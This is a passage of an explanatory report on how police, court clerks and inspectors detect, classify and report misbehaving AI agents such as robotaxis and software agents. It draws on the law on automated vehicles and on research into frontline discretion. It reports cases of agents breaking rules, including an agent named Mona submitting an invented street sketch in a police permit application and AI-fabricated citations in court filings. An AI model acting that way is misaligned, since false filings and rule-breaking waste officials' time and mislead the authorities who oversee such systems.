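# How frontline officials can detect and respond to misbehaving AI agents in the field

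## AI agents in public and the officials who meet them

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Some agents control machines. A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, drives itself to the destination a passenger enters. Other agents work only through software. A motorist can tell one to contest a parking fine, and it will look up the rules, write the appeal and submit it through the city's web form. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent, although the distinction is less clear when someone pastes its answer into a form and submits it.

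An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and on whose behalf it acts. Its developer is the company that built the agent or the AI model inside it. Sometimes one company is both. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary with the largest robotaxi service in the United States, develops the driving system and runs the cars. But in the parking appeal, the operator is the motorist, and the developer is a technology company that knows nothing about the fine.

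A frontline official is a public employee who deals directly with people, premises or filings, such as a police officer, restaurant inspector, court clerk or emergency dispatcher. Political scientists call this workforce street-level bureaucracy and have mostly studied how its members treat other people. These officials now also deal with the work of AI agents. Few of them took the job to supervise AI, but when an agent does something wrong on the road or at a counter, they are more likely than the regulator to be there.

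What an official can do about it depends a good deal on where the encounter happens.

### Machines in the street

Robotaxis, sidewalk delivery robots and delivery drones are the easiest agents to observe, because they are physical objects that an officer can watch, often with a company's name on the side. But they have no driver. When a human driver is in the way, an officer shouts or waves and the driver usually moves. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel and may not have a passenger either. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, where as many as five Waymo cars blocked police and emergency crews responding to an active shooting. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state regulators' data to show that 47.9% of the miles Waymo's cars drove in California between July and September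 2026 had no rider aboard.

The people who can answer an officer's questions work remotely. Waymo has a team that helps cars in difficulty, and Hubbard counts 161,824 such interventions in California in those three months, about four for every hundred rides. State law also requires robotaxi companies to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency responders and to fit certain cars with a two-way voice link, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. An officer can therefore often reach a person, but that person was probably not controlling the car when it went wrong and may have to work out what happened much as the officer does.

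Driverless cars act at the speed of traffic, which a person can follow by eye, and their failures can be very slow. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority wrote to the state's utilities regulator about a series of 9-1-1 calls over driverless cars, and described unplanned stops that lasted from minutes to hours. Pace is more of a problem with a fleet than with a single car, because many cars run the same software and can fail in the same way at once. The Assembly paper gives an example from December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic signals across San Francisco and Waymo cars stopped on the roads.

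Encounters of this sort are now routine in some cities. By Hubbard's figures, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and one and a half times as many as a year earlier. In February, Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six U.S. metropolitan areas. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reported that by October the company was averaging more than half a million paid rides a week with roughly 4,000 cars. The plan in the title comes from unnamed people who spoke to the news site Semafor. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 American cities with Waymo service and 15 more that the company lists as next.

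Waymo cars are much more common in some cities than in others. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only 50 or more in Houston. A traffic officer in San Francisco will probably pass several on every shift, while an officer in Houston may seldom deal with one, and so have little chance to learn how they normally behave.

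Delivery robots are smaller and slower, and the public knows less about their numbers. *Serve結盟Grubhub擴大機器人外送版圖 進駐八大美國城市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 商傳媒, puts the fleet of one American company, Serve Robotics, at more than 2,000 sidewalk robots and says its service reaches eight major cities. In December 2026 the company extended its deliveries to Chicago neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (Gray, 2026). Avride, whose robots carry Uber Eats orders in Arlington, Virginia, would not tell ARLnow how many it runs there (*Delivery robots' presence expands in Arlington amid regionwide shift*, 2026).

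### Software agents at public offices

An official at a public office sees only the finished permit application or court filing, or hears only a voice on the telephone. A written document may contain no sign of whether a person wrote it alone, used a chatbot's help, or left the whole job to an agent.

Freiberger's *Lawyers Are No Longer Needed As People Use AI To Flood Courts* tells of a man whose handwritten complaint an American federal court quickly threw out. He came back with many polished, properly formatted filings made with AI help, and the clerks faced hours of extra work captioning them and entering them in the record. The account describes no broken rule, and the man may well have submitted every document himself. But the case shows that clerks can no longer take correct formatting as even weak evidence that someone with training prepared a document.

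The clerk has an advantage over the officer in the street because a filing normally carries a name and an address. If an agent did the work, the person named is usually its operator, and the clerk or the judge can question that person. The answers may not help, since people sign documents they have not checked. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material, such as citations of cases that never existed. Most of the decisions concern people who represented themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists a hundred cases so far in the United Kingdom alone, including suspected ones. The database and the tracker cover only errors that somebody caught, so they do not show how many got through.

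Speed matters more in the courts than on the road. Software can draft a motion in minutes, and a clerk who must read, label and enter each one cannot keep up by working a little harder. The best measurements come from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), which covers more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11% of cases involved people without a lawyer, but in the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of entries these cases added to court records in their first 180 days had also risen 158% above the average from before capable language models. Each entry is a motion, response, order or hearing that someone at the court has to handle.

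There were 41,490 self-represented cases in the 2025 fiscal year, according to The Decoder's *AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*, up from an earlier average of about 23,000 a year reported in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of some 2.8 million filings, also found a rise in the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer, from 11.33% to 16.94%. State and local courts, which have simpler rules, hear over 90% of American civil cases, and Shah and Levy expect an even larger effect there.

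Shah and Levy ran a detector of AI-written text on a random sample of 1,600 court complaints. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. In 800 earlier checks on documents from before the technology spread, it had raised only one false alarm. They call their study descriptive because everyone got access to the new models at about the same time, which leaves no unaffected group of litigants for comparison. A more important limit for the oversight of agents is that the detector cannot show whether a person read, corrected and filed the AI-written text, or an agent drafted and filed it without anyone checking. Complaints that agents filed unchecked are presumably a small part of the 18%, but nobody seems to have counted them. Benefits offices, licensing departments and public telephone lines do not appear to publish even a rough estimate of how much of what they receive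 is AI-generated.

### An agency's own agents

Public bodies also deploy agents themselves. An agency might use one to answer enquiries, sort applications or update case files. The agency is then the operator, and the official who notices a mistake is one of its own staff, such as a caseworker who opens a file and finds that the agent has closed the wrong claim.

That caseworker can in principle see far more than a police officer or a court clerk, because the file, the rules and the history of the case are all available. But there may be no record of what the agent did. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed officials at six German agencies and found that few had requirements specifically for logging or overseeing AI. It is also unclear whom the caseworker should ask. An agent that answers the public's questions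 may depend on the IT department, the customer service unit and whoever controls the data, each of which knows only its own part.

An agent's pace causes a different problem inside an agency. In the agencies that Schmitz and colleagues studied, specialist units for data protection or cybersecurity checked a project when something triggered a review, such as a new type of data or a new stage of deployment, and generally did not monitor it after approving it. But an agent keeps acting after approval, in many small steps across several departments, and the specialists cannot examine each one. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the oversight has to move to the staff who work with the agent every day. This is difficult because, according to their interviews, staff outside the digital units often had heavy workloads and limited digital skills, and tended to see supervising imperfect software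 as one more burden.

Six interviews are limited evidence, particularly as the officials all came from a course that one of the researchers coordinated. There also seems to be no public count of the agents that government agencies run. News reports more often concern officials who use AI as a tool. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case and told it to write a victim's statement that would bring the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal judges condemned the practice. The officer chose the material, gave the instruction and was plainly answerable for the result, so Copilot was not acting as an agent. It is much harder to identify the person who made a choice when an agent works through hundreds of files overnight.

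### From the sighting to the regulator

A series of steps separates an agent's misconduct from a correction by someone with the power to order one, and a failure at any step can leave the misconduct uncorrected.

Detecting a violation begins with a judgment about the rules. A violation is conduct by an agent that breaks a legal rule, whatever its cause. Five driverless cars blocking an emergency crew are obviously a problem, but whether they are a violation depends on laws that legislators mostly wrote for human drivers. Next, an official has to notice the conduct. San Francisco's transportation authority thought that the stalled cars it heard about were probably a fraction of the total, because few people are on the street late at night and many people would not think to call 9-1-1 about a stationary car.

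The next step is attribution, which means linking the conduct to a particular agent and then to the operator or developer responsible for it. An official can make much of this link from a car's number plate, but a court filing gives the clerk a person's name without showing which agent, if any, produced it. The official may have to respond on the spot, often before anyone has settled who is responsible, by getting the car out of the road, sending the filing back or asking a supervisor to switch off the agency's agent.

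Afterwards the official can write a field report, which records the agent's conduct and goes to someone who can act on it. California has a special form for driverless cars, the notice of noncompliance, which a police officer addresses to the manufacturer. The last step is escalation, which means passing the matter to a body with stronger powers or more expertise. California's experience suggests that this step can easily fail. Dispatchers in San Francisco were taking calls about stopped driverless cars by January 2023. Yet the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues and can withdraw the cars' permits, knew of such stoppages only through social media and news reports, according to the Assembly paper.

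This failure can be described only because driverless cars are unusually well documented. California's regulators collect counts of trips, miles, collisions and calls for remote help, and legislators hold hearings. There is a lot of evidence, but most of it concerns one state and one company. There is much less evidence about software agents. Researchers can measure how much text AI models write and how many invented citations judges catch, but they have hardly studied the agents themselves or the officials who deal with them.

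## When an agent's conduct is a violation

Whether an AI agent has committed a violation depends on what it did and what the law requires, not on why it did it. A driverless car that runs a red light has committed a violation whether its camera failed, its developer tuned it to drive fast or a remote worker gave it a bad instruction. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), a legal paper on advanced AI, likewise starts from the premise that agents' conduct will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever legal status agents turn out to have.

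Many offences depend on what somebody knew or intended, which makes them hard to apply to an AI agent. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* addresses this by using a hypothetical driver. A vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if, with its self-driving feature switched on, it does something that would be an offence, or would incur a penalty charge, had a person been in control. The test assumes that nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind, so it covers speeding but not offences that require proof of intent.

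California's looser wording, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, lets a police officer record an "alleged violation" by an autonomous vehicle while its technology is engaged. The record creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute what happened. Leaving out that presumption seems right, because even a car that is safe overall will sometimes break a rule, and a dangerous one may not have broken any yet.

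### Malfunction, misuse and nuisance

An agent malfunctions when it fails to work as its developer intended, and this often breaks no rule. If a robotaxi loses a sensor and pulls into a legal parking space, the developer has a fault to deal with, but the traffic police have no violation to address. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* treats such failures separately from traffic violations. A manufacturer applying for a deployment permit must report system failures if its cars need a person ready to take over, or cases where cars became stuck if they don't need one. It must report these even if no rule was broken.

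A violation can also occur without a malfunction. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) described cars that used to yield to everybody but now drove assertively and bent traffic laws. If a developer has tuned its cars to push into gaps, a car that breaks a rule while doing so may be working as designed.

Misuse is the operator's act, but it can also make the agent's conduct a violation. A motorist who tells an agent to invent a medical emergency for a parking appeal has misused it, and if the appeal breaks a rule against false statements, the agent's conduct is a violation too. Other misuse breaches only the developer's terms of service, which no public official enforces. The British Act addresses misuse of self-driving cars. A person in the driving seat normally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, but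 loses this protection by deliberately tampering with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

A lawful nuisance annoys or obstructs people without breaking a rule. The older, over-polite Waymo cars were a nuisance to anyone in a hurry behind them. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* reports a complaint that a Waymo in Austin sat outside a church's parking garage for more than five minutes during Sunday services, blocking anyone from entering or leaving. Whether that was lawful depends on exactly where the car stood and on local stopping rules.

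Lawmakers can also turn a nuisance into a violation. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports a new rule that penalises companies when their cars are in the way for more than 30 minutes. A 25-minute blockage escapes that penalty, even if it delays an ambulance. The law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that British regulators will be able to issue notices to companies over "inconvenience" or "annoyance" to road users, but only if the company has also failed to meet a regulatory requirement.

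An officer who finds a robotaxi stopped across a traffic lane can seldom tell why it is there. The software may have failed, the car may have stopped as designed because it detected an obstacle, or the company may have sent it somewhere it had no permission to operate. The car may even be waiting lawfully. Most of the evidence that would settle the question is in the company's logs. A clerk who finds a false statement in an application is not much better placed, because an applicant who lied has every reason to blame the software. Officials could hardly ever call something a violation if they had to establish its cause first.

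### The San Bruno U-turn

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, a city south of San Francisco, saw a traffic violation but had nobody to cite because the car was empty. Officers were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025) dates the incident to Friday night, while The Business Journal (2025) dates it to early on Saturday, 27 September. The car pulled over and connected the officers to a Waymo employee through its built-in voice link, according to KTNV's *Waymo self-driving car gets pulled over by police for an illegal U-turn*. The department explained online that it had issued no ticket because "our citation books don't have a box for 'robot'".

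The joke was a fair summary of the law. Newsday (2025) reported Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol as saying that police could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation, though they could leave a parking ticket with the vehicle. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), explained in Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that a moving citation had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's driving licence. The officers knew which company was responsible and had one of its employees on the phone, but no rule let them cite the company. Many commenters on the department's post were outraged that the police had not ticketed it anyway.

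The officers reported what they called a "glitch" to Waymo and hoped that reprogramming would prevent another. They had no way of knowing whether it was a glitch, because a missed sign, a map error and a setting that favoured quick routes would all have looked the same from a patrol car. In a statement quoted in *Cops see illegal U-turn 'right in front of them'* (Sweeney, 2025), Waymo said that its system is designed to follow the rules of the road and that it was looking into the matter, but the company did not give a cause.

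California has since closed part of the gap by allowing officers to issue notices of noncompliance from 1 July 2026. Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* (2025) pointed out that the underlying bill defines no specific punishment. A human driver who makes the same turn can expect a ticket that counts against a licence. Philip Ting, the former state assemblyman who wrote the bill, therefore overstated its effect when he said it would treat driverless cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel". More than two months after the notices began, DeGeurin still placed human drivers and driverless cars in "two different legal realities".

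### Counting parking tickets

Parking never had this gap, because the ticket goes to the vehicle, whether or not anyone is there to receive it, and the registered owner pays. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that somebody filmed a Waymo driving around San Francisco in November 2026 with a parking ticket still on its windscreen. Cities therefore already have several years of counts for parking violations.

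Waymo's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). That is fewer than two tickets a day in 2024, about 11 in 2025 and about 21 in 2026. The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008.

But the company also had many more cars to park. Gazetteer SF reports that its Bay Area fleet had more than 800 cars in the summer of 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. Dividing the tickets by those numbers gives a little over five per car per year in 2025 and a little over six in 2026. Daily tickets rose by about 80%, but tickets per car rose by only about a fifth. Even that rise may not be real, because the fleet figures are minimums, cover a wider area than the city, and each give the fleet's size at a single moment while it was growing.

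Tickets per stop would be a fairer comparison with human drivers than tickets per car, because a robotaxi stops for passengers all day while a private car may park only a few times. For cars that wait at the kerb between rides, tickets per hour parked might be better. Ticket counts also depend on enforcement, since a ticket records only a violation that somebody saw. A city that hires more parking officers will write more tickets even if the cars behave as before.

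Austin had issued only 83 tickets to Waymo's cars by July 2026, nearly two years after the first, according to city records that The Wall Street Journal obtained and Carscoops summarised. San Francisco issued about a hundred times as many in less than 19 months. The two cities differ in fleet size, kerb rules and enforcement effort, so these counts don't show that Waymo's cars park better in Austin.

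Some of the Austin figures are useful even without a denominator. Of the 83 tickets, 64 were for parking in tow-away zones, which suggests a particular fault in how the cars choose where to stop. A developer could look for that fault and fix it. The published breakdown adds up to 86, so either some tickets fall under two headings or one of the figures is wrong.

### Who answers for the conduct

Holding the owner responsible is the simplest arrangement, because an official needs only a number plate. But it is a weak way to change how an agent behaves. San Francisco's fines average about $115 a ticket, which a large company can treat as a cost of doing business. If private buyers come to own self-driving cars, the owners who pay the fines won't be able to change the software.

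California sends its notices to the manufacturer because, in Groveman's words, it is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". The DMV can also restrict a manufacturer's permit by limiting the number of cars, their hours or their area of operation, or by requiring a human test driver on board. Holding the manufacturer responsible suits Waymo, which both develops and operates its cars. It would work less well if one company built the system and another ran the fleet, because some violations, such as sending a car out in conditions it cannot handle, would be the fleet company's fault.

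The British Act provides for that split. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer, with general responsibility for keeping it capable of driving safely and legally. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* describe authorisation as the step that identifies the responsible organisation, and its name goes into a public register. For journeys with nobody in charge on board, the Act also lets the government license an operator to detect and deal with problems. A vehicle counts as driving "legally" if its risk of committing an infraction is acceptably low, so the law expects some violations, but even one is a ground for suspending the authorisation. Most of this is untested. In September 2026, Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act* still described full implementation as yet to come.

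Software agents have no comparable permit or register, so a clerk can turn only to whoever signed the form. The general law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, does not make the AI system a responsible party. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that an AI system cannot be an agent in the common-law sense. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that these systems are fundamentally software, and uses agency law to list harms their builders should prevent. On this view, the people who deployed or built the system are responsible for a false statement in a permit application.

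*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties on the agent itself. The agent would be a "legal actor", meaning that the law would treat its actions as its own and could judge whether they broke a duty. It would not need to be a legal person, because an entity can have duties without rights. In response to the objection that AI is only a tool, the paper argues that although we blame the stabber and not the knife, if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

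The proposal to give AI agents legal duties rests partly on how the law treats human agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a separate analysis of the proposal, explains that an employee who breaks the law on an employer's orders remains accountable for it, which makes it harder for employers to profit from having others break the law for them. An AI agent with no legal duties of its own would remove that check.

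Intent is the obvious difficulty, because many legal duties depend on a mental state. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two law professors, argue that AI systems are risky agents without intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention is largely a disposition to pursue a goal, which software can have, and that courts already infer what people intended from what they did. The question is far from settled. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) do not state a consensus.

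The proposal would change less for a frontline official than it first appears. An agent cannot pay a fine or lose a driving licence, so somebody else still has to receive the ticket. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this and would keep developers and users accountable alongside the agent. Their argument is strongest for AI agents that government agencies use themselves, because legal immunities often protect the state and its employees from being held to account afterwards. A duty to build those agents to refuse illegal instructions might prevent harm that nobody could later sue over.

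### Three hard cases

Suppose a delivery robot stops on a kerb ramp, the slope wheelchair users take from the pavement to the road. A car parked there would usually get a ticket. Whether the robot is committing a violation depends on whether local law treats it as a vehicle or has a separate rule for pavement robots. If neither applies, the stop is lawful, even though it may force someone in a wheelchair to turn back. A flat battery would explain the stop but wouldn't change whether it is a violation. An official who reported only violations would miss this case, so there is good reason to report serious obstructions too and let someone else decide whether the rules need changing.

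In a real case from 2026, Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. The agent applied to the police online for permission to put seats outside and included a sketch it had generated of the street, which it had never seen. Willison (2026), who quotes the company's account, adds that the police sent the application back for revision. Mona eventually got the permit, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*.

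An invented drawing in an official application looks like a false statement, but false-statement offences usually require the applicant to know that the statement is false. Submitting the drawing would probably not be a violation under a test like the British one for cars, which assumes that nobody can prove a state of mind. It might be one under the approach of O'Keefe and colleagues, since the agent had no basis for the drawing. Misuse is also arguable, because Andon Labs told the agent to work out the operational details. Willison's complaint is about nuisance, because the experiment took up the time of officials who had never agreed to take part. The police treated the sketch as they might have treated any applicant's poor drawing, which was sensible given what they could see.

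Finally, a robotaxi might cross a solid line to avoid a child who has run into the road. If the law would excuse a human driver, the British test should excuse the car too. But some excuses depend on what the driver believed, and it is unclear how a court would apply them to an imaginary driver, whose beliefs nobody can prove. In California, an officer who saw only the swerve could record an alleged violation, and the manufacturer could contest it by explaining that the car was avoiding a child. The proof might have to come from the company itself, because the recorder that California requires stores sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision and might not save any when the car avoids one.

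## Discretion, workload and routine in frontline work

An official who sees a clear violation may still do nothing. A police officer who watches a robotaxi roll through a stop sign may be responding to a burglary, and a court clerk who notices an odd citation may have dozens of filings left to enter that day. Discretion is an official's freedom to choose whether and how to apply a rule in a particular case. Political scientists have studied it for decades, but very little of their research concerns AI agents, so any lesson about handling these agents is an extrapolation.

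### How frontline choices become policy

The term "street-level bureaucracy" comes from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argued that legislatures and senior managers make less of public policy than people suppose, and that much of it takes shape in the "crowded offices and daily encounters" where officials deal with the public. These officials have wide discretion in individual cases, and when many of them choose in similar ways, their choices add up to what the agency does. For example, a city may have a law against double parking, but if its officers nearly always ignore delivery vans, vans may in practice double-park there.

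More rules don't necessarily reduce discretion. Police officers enforce so many laws that they could not arrest someone for every infraction they see in a day, so they have to choose which ones to act on. Welfare regulations can be so long and change so often that staff follow only the basic ones. Lipsky also thinks that the public wants officials to keep some discretion. Many situations are too complicated to script, and people expect officials to show compassion in unusual cases as well as to treat everybody alike.

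Officials can also bend a category to fit what they think is right. Rules at American veterans' hospitals once barred doctors from treating outpatients, except for tests and similar care before an expected admission. Doctors seem to have put many patients on the pre-admission list with no plan to admit them. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient treatment, one took 148 patients into the new programme in five months, and its pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73. Similarly, an officer who has no code for a robotaxi's behaviour might log it as a traffic hazard or a broken-down vehicle, and anyone who later searched the records for AI agents would miss it.

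Lipsky treats discretion as a matter of degree and gives patrol officers on traffic duty as an example of staff with little of it. His theory should therefore explain less about a parking officer who tickets every car on a street than about a patrol officer who comes across a stalled robotaxi between two emergency calls.

### Coping with too much work

Most frontline officials could treat any one person with care and flexibility, but they don't have time to do so for everyone. Extra effort doesn't solve this, because an agency that becomes more helpful tends to attract more requests. Officials therefore develop coping habits, which Lipsky shows often conflict with official policy even though the agency could hardly function without them.

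One habit of frontline workers is to ration their service. To protect tenants, housing inspectors in Boston were required to try more than once to reach anyone who had complained. Some became adept at visiting when the tenant was likely to be out, so that they could drop the case after three failed visits. A police department that required officers to telephone a robotaxi company before reporting its car could create the same opportunity, since an officer who spent ten minutes on hold would have a respectable reason to drop the report.

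Officials also save time by sorting people and events into familiar types and responding to the type. This works badly for anything new, and the types can turn into prejudice. One vivid incident may influence officials more than many routine ones. An officer who once spent half an hour trying to move a driverless car could easily come to regard all of them as obstructions, or decide that dealing with them is never worth the trouble.

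A third habit is to favour the cases most likely to end well, which researchers call creaming. Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* describes public defenders who choose a few cases to fight at trial and settle the rest as best they can. The lawyers get some satisfaction from doing those few cases properly, and the chosen clients benefit, but nobody outside the office has approved the choice.

Officials may even change their idea of what the job is. A police officer who privately believes that the job is to keep order does not feel neglectful when ignoring a minor offence on a quiet street. Specialist units can have a similar effect by letting everyone else stop thinking about a problem. Lipsky argues that the existence of community relations officers can relieve their colleagues of concern for how they treat minorities. A police unit for autonomous vehicles would build useful expertise, but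 patrol officers might then assume that driverless cars were that unit's business.

Workloads vary greatly between services. Ho and Elias's *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (2019) reports that the food programme for Seattle and the rest of King County has about 11,000 permitted establishments to inspect. American federal court clerks face a surge in filings from people without lawyers, so they must either read each document faster or let the queue grow.

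Staffing is a political choice. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka argues on the book website Rorotoko that the public tends to blame frontline officials first when things go wrong, although their working conditions largely reflect what the public has chosen to spend. If a city gives its officers a new form for driverless cars but no extra time to fill it in, many of the forms will stay blank because of the city's choice.

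### Judging the person or the rule

Maynard-Moody and Musheno (2012), in *Social Equities and Inequities in Practice*, question this picture of overworked officials adapting the rules. They see officials as people who improvise and use practical judgment, and they doubt the usual account, in which legislators write rules, managers try to enforce them and discretion is whatever escapes their control. Their fieldwork with police officers, teachers and counsellors suggested that officials often decide first what sort of person they are facing, then use the rules to help someone who seems to deserve it or to be strict with someone who doesn't.

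The two accounts predict much of the same behaviour but attribute it to different causes. If workload is the main reason officials ignore violations, a quiet shift or a larger staff should lead to more enforcement. If judgments about people matter more, an officer with plenty of time will still let a frightened new driver go with a warning and ticket a rude driver.

AI agents complicate the second account in particular. An officer who stops an empty robotaxi has no driver to listen to or let off. The officer might then apply the law strictly and treat every such car alike, which would be fairer than the treatment human drivers get. Or the officer might see no point in enforcing a rule against a machine. Feelings about the company could also replace feelings about the driver. In a public office, officials often still deal with an identifiable person. A clerk can see whether a clumsy AI-written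 application came from an anxious tenant or a large landlord, and may respond differently to each.

### When software designers make the choices

Computers have already changed who exercises discretion in some public agencies. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in Dutch student grants. Officials once set each grant by personal judgment, sometimes on strange grounds. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Officials also gave some women less than men because women could sew their own clothes.

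The agency began to install computers in the 1960s, and somebody had to write a standard rule for each step it automated. At first, officials worked through a screen that limited what they could enter, a stage that Bovens and Zouridis call screen-level bureaucracy. In the later, system-level stage, software makes most decisions, and the analysts and designers who build it make the important choices. A single design choice can affect every applicant, though the designers never meet any of them.

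Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and settle about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. They make no claims about the police, schools or courts, and they cite research in which inspectors with new digital systems still found ways to protect their discretion. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, likewise conclude that AI redistributes discretion among levels of an organisation, and that the effect depends heavily on the task.

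The theory is about agencies' own software, but it also helps to explain a difficulty with a company's driverless cars. A human driver decides on the spot whether to wait in front of a garage entrance or go round the block, while engineers have largely made that decision in advance for every robotaxi in the fleet. An officer's warning may change how a human drives tomorrow, but it won't change how a robotaxi drives unless it reaches the engineers. Similarly, a caseworker in a public agency who reopens a wrongly closed claim helps one person, but the agency may go on closing others for the same reason. In both cases, the official's traditional remedy of dealing sensibly with the case at hand leaves the cause in place.

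### What discretion was worth in Gujarat

The best experiment on selective enforcement suggests that it can work much better than treating everyone the same. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator had strict standards to enforce and too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required.

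*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a J-PAL project summary, describes the design. The researchers randomly chose 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants for extra inspections. Each was to get a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average. The regulator could not direct the extra visits to the plants it suspected most.

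The programme more than doubled the number of inspections, but the plants' compliance improved only slightly. The extra inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones the regulator chose itself, so Duflo and colleagues suspected they had gone to the wrong plants. When free to choose, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model of these choices, the researchers estimated that an inspection assigned by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as one assigned at random.

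That ratio comes from simulations. The experiment increased the number of inspections and removed the regulator's choice at the same time, so separating the two effects required a model. The regulator's information about pollution was poor, and Duflo and colleagues found that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Discretion was still valuable because officials had at least a rough idea of where the worst offenders were.

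An officer in the street often has less information. Waymo's cars look much alike, and nothing on the outside shows which one has a bad map or a recent software change. The Gujarat result is also about where a regulator sends its inspectors, not whether an officer acts on something already in view, so it gives more support to letting a regulator choose which companies to investigate than to letting patrol officers choose which violations to record.

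### Why two inspectors disagree

An experiment in King County shows how much depends on which official is present. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, randomly assigned half of the county's food safety inspectors to review one another's work. According to Notice & Comment's *Physician, Review Thyself!*, each of these inspectors spent one day a week for sixteen weeks with a randomly selected colleague. The two visited a restaurant together, scored it separately and then compared results.

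Inspectors who looked at the same kitchen at the same time disagreed in 60% of the inspections. Ho and Elias add that even inspectors who agreed about the risks to food sometimes differed over whether to cite a problem, or under which part of the code. The county used the disagreements to find the most confusing items, then wrote guidance and trained staff on them.

Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out on their own. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17% to 19% more violations, and appeared to make their work more consistent. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, according to the law school magazine Stanford Lawyer. This is good evidence that inspectors differ in how they enforce the rules, and that contact with colleagues can reduce those differences.

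Other influences have little to do with the business being inspected. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (2018) mentions earlier research in which the accuracy of private audits varied with the inspector's gender and experience. The researchers in the title, Ibáñez and Toffel, studied 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in three American states and concluded that schedules also matter. Schedules are far easier for an agency to change than an inspector's temperament.

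King County also found that officials may write down less when a record has greater consequences. The county introduced public ratings for restaurants in stages, and sent in independent inspectors who recorded conditions without reporting them to the owners. After eighteen months the independent inspectors had found no appreciable change in food handling, but the county's own inspectors were citing fewer critical violations, the kind most directly linked to illness. Ho and Elias read this as a sign that the ratings had made the county's inspectors more lenient.

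Police officers might be similarly reluctant to report a robotaxi if a single notice could cost the company its permit. But part of a food inspector's reluctance may come from having to face the owner, which an officer reporting an empty car doesn't have to do. It would be worth checking whether the penalty or the personal contact matters more before any regulator attaches automatic penalties to officers' notices.

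### Discretion as a limited budget

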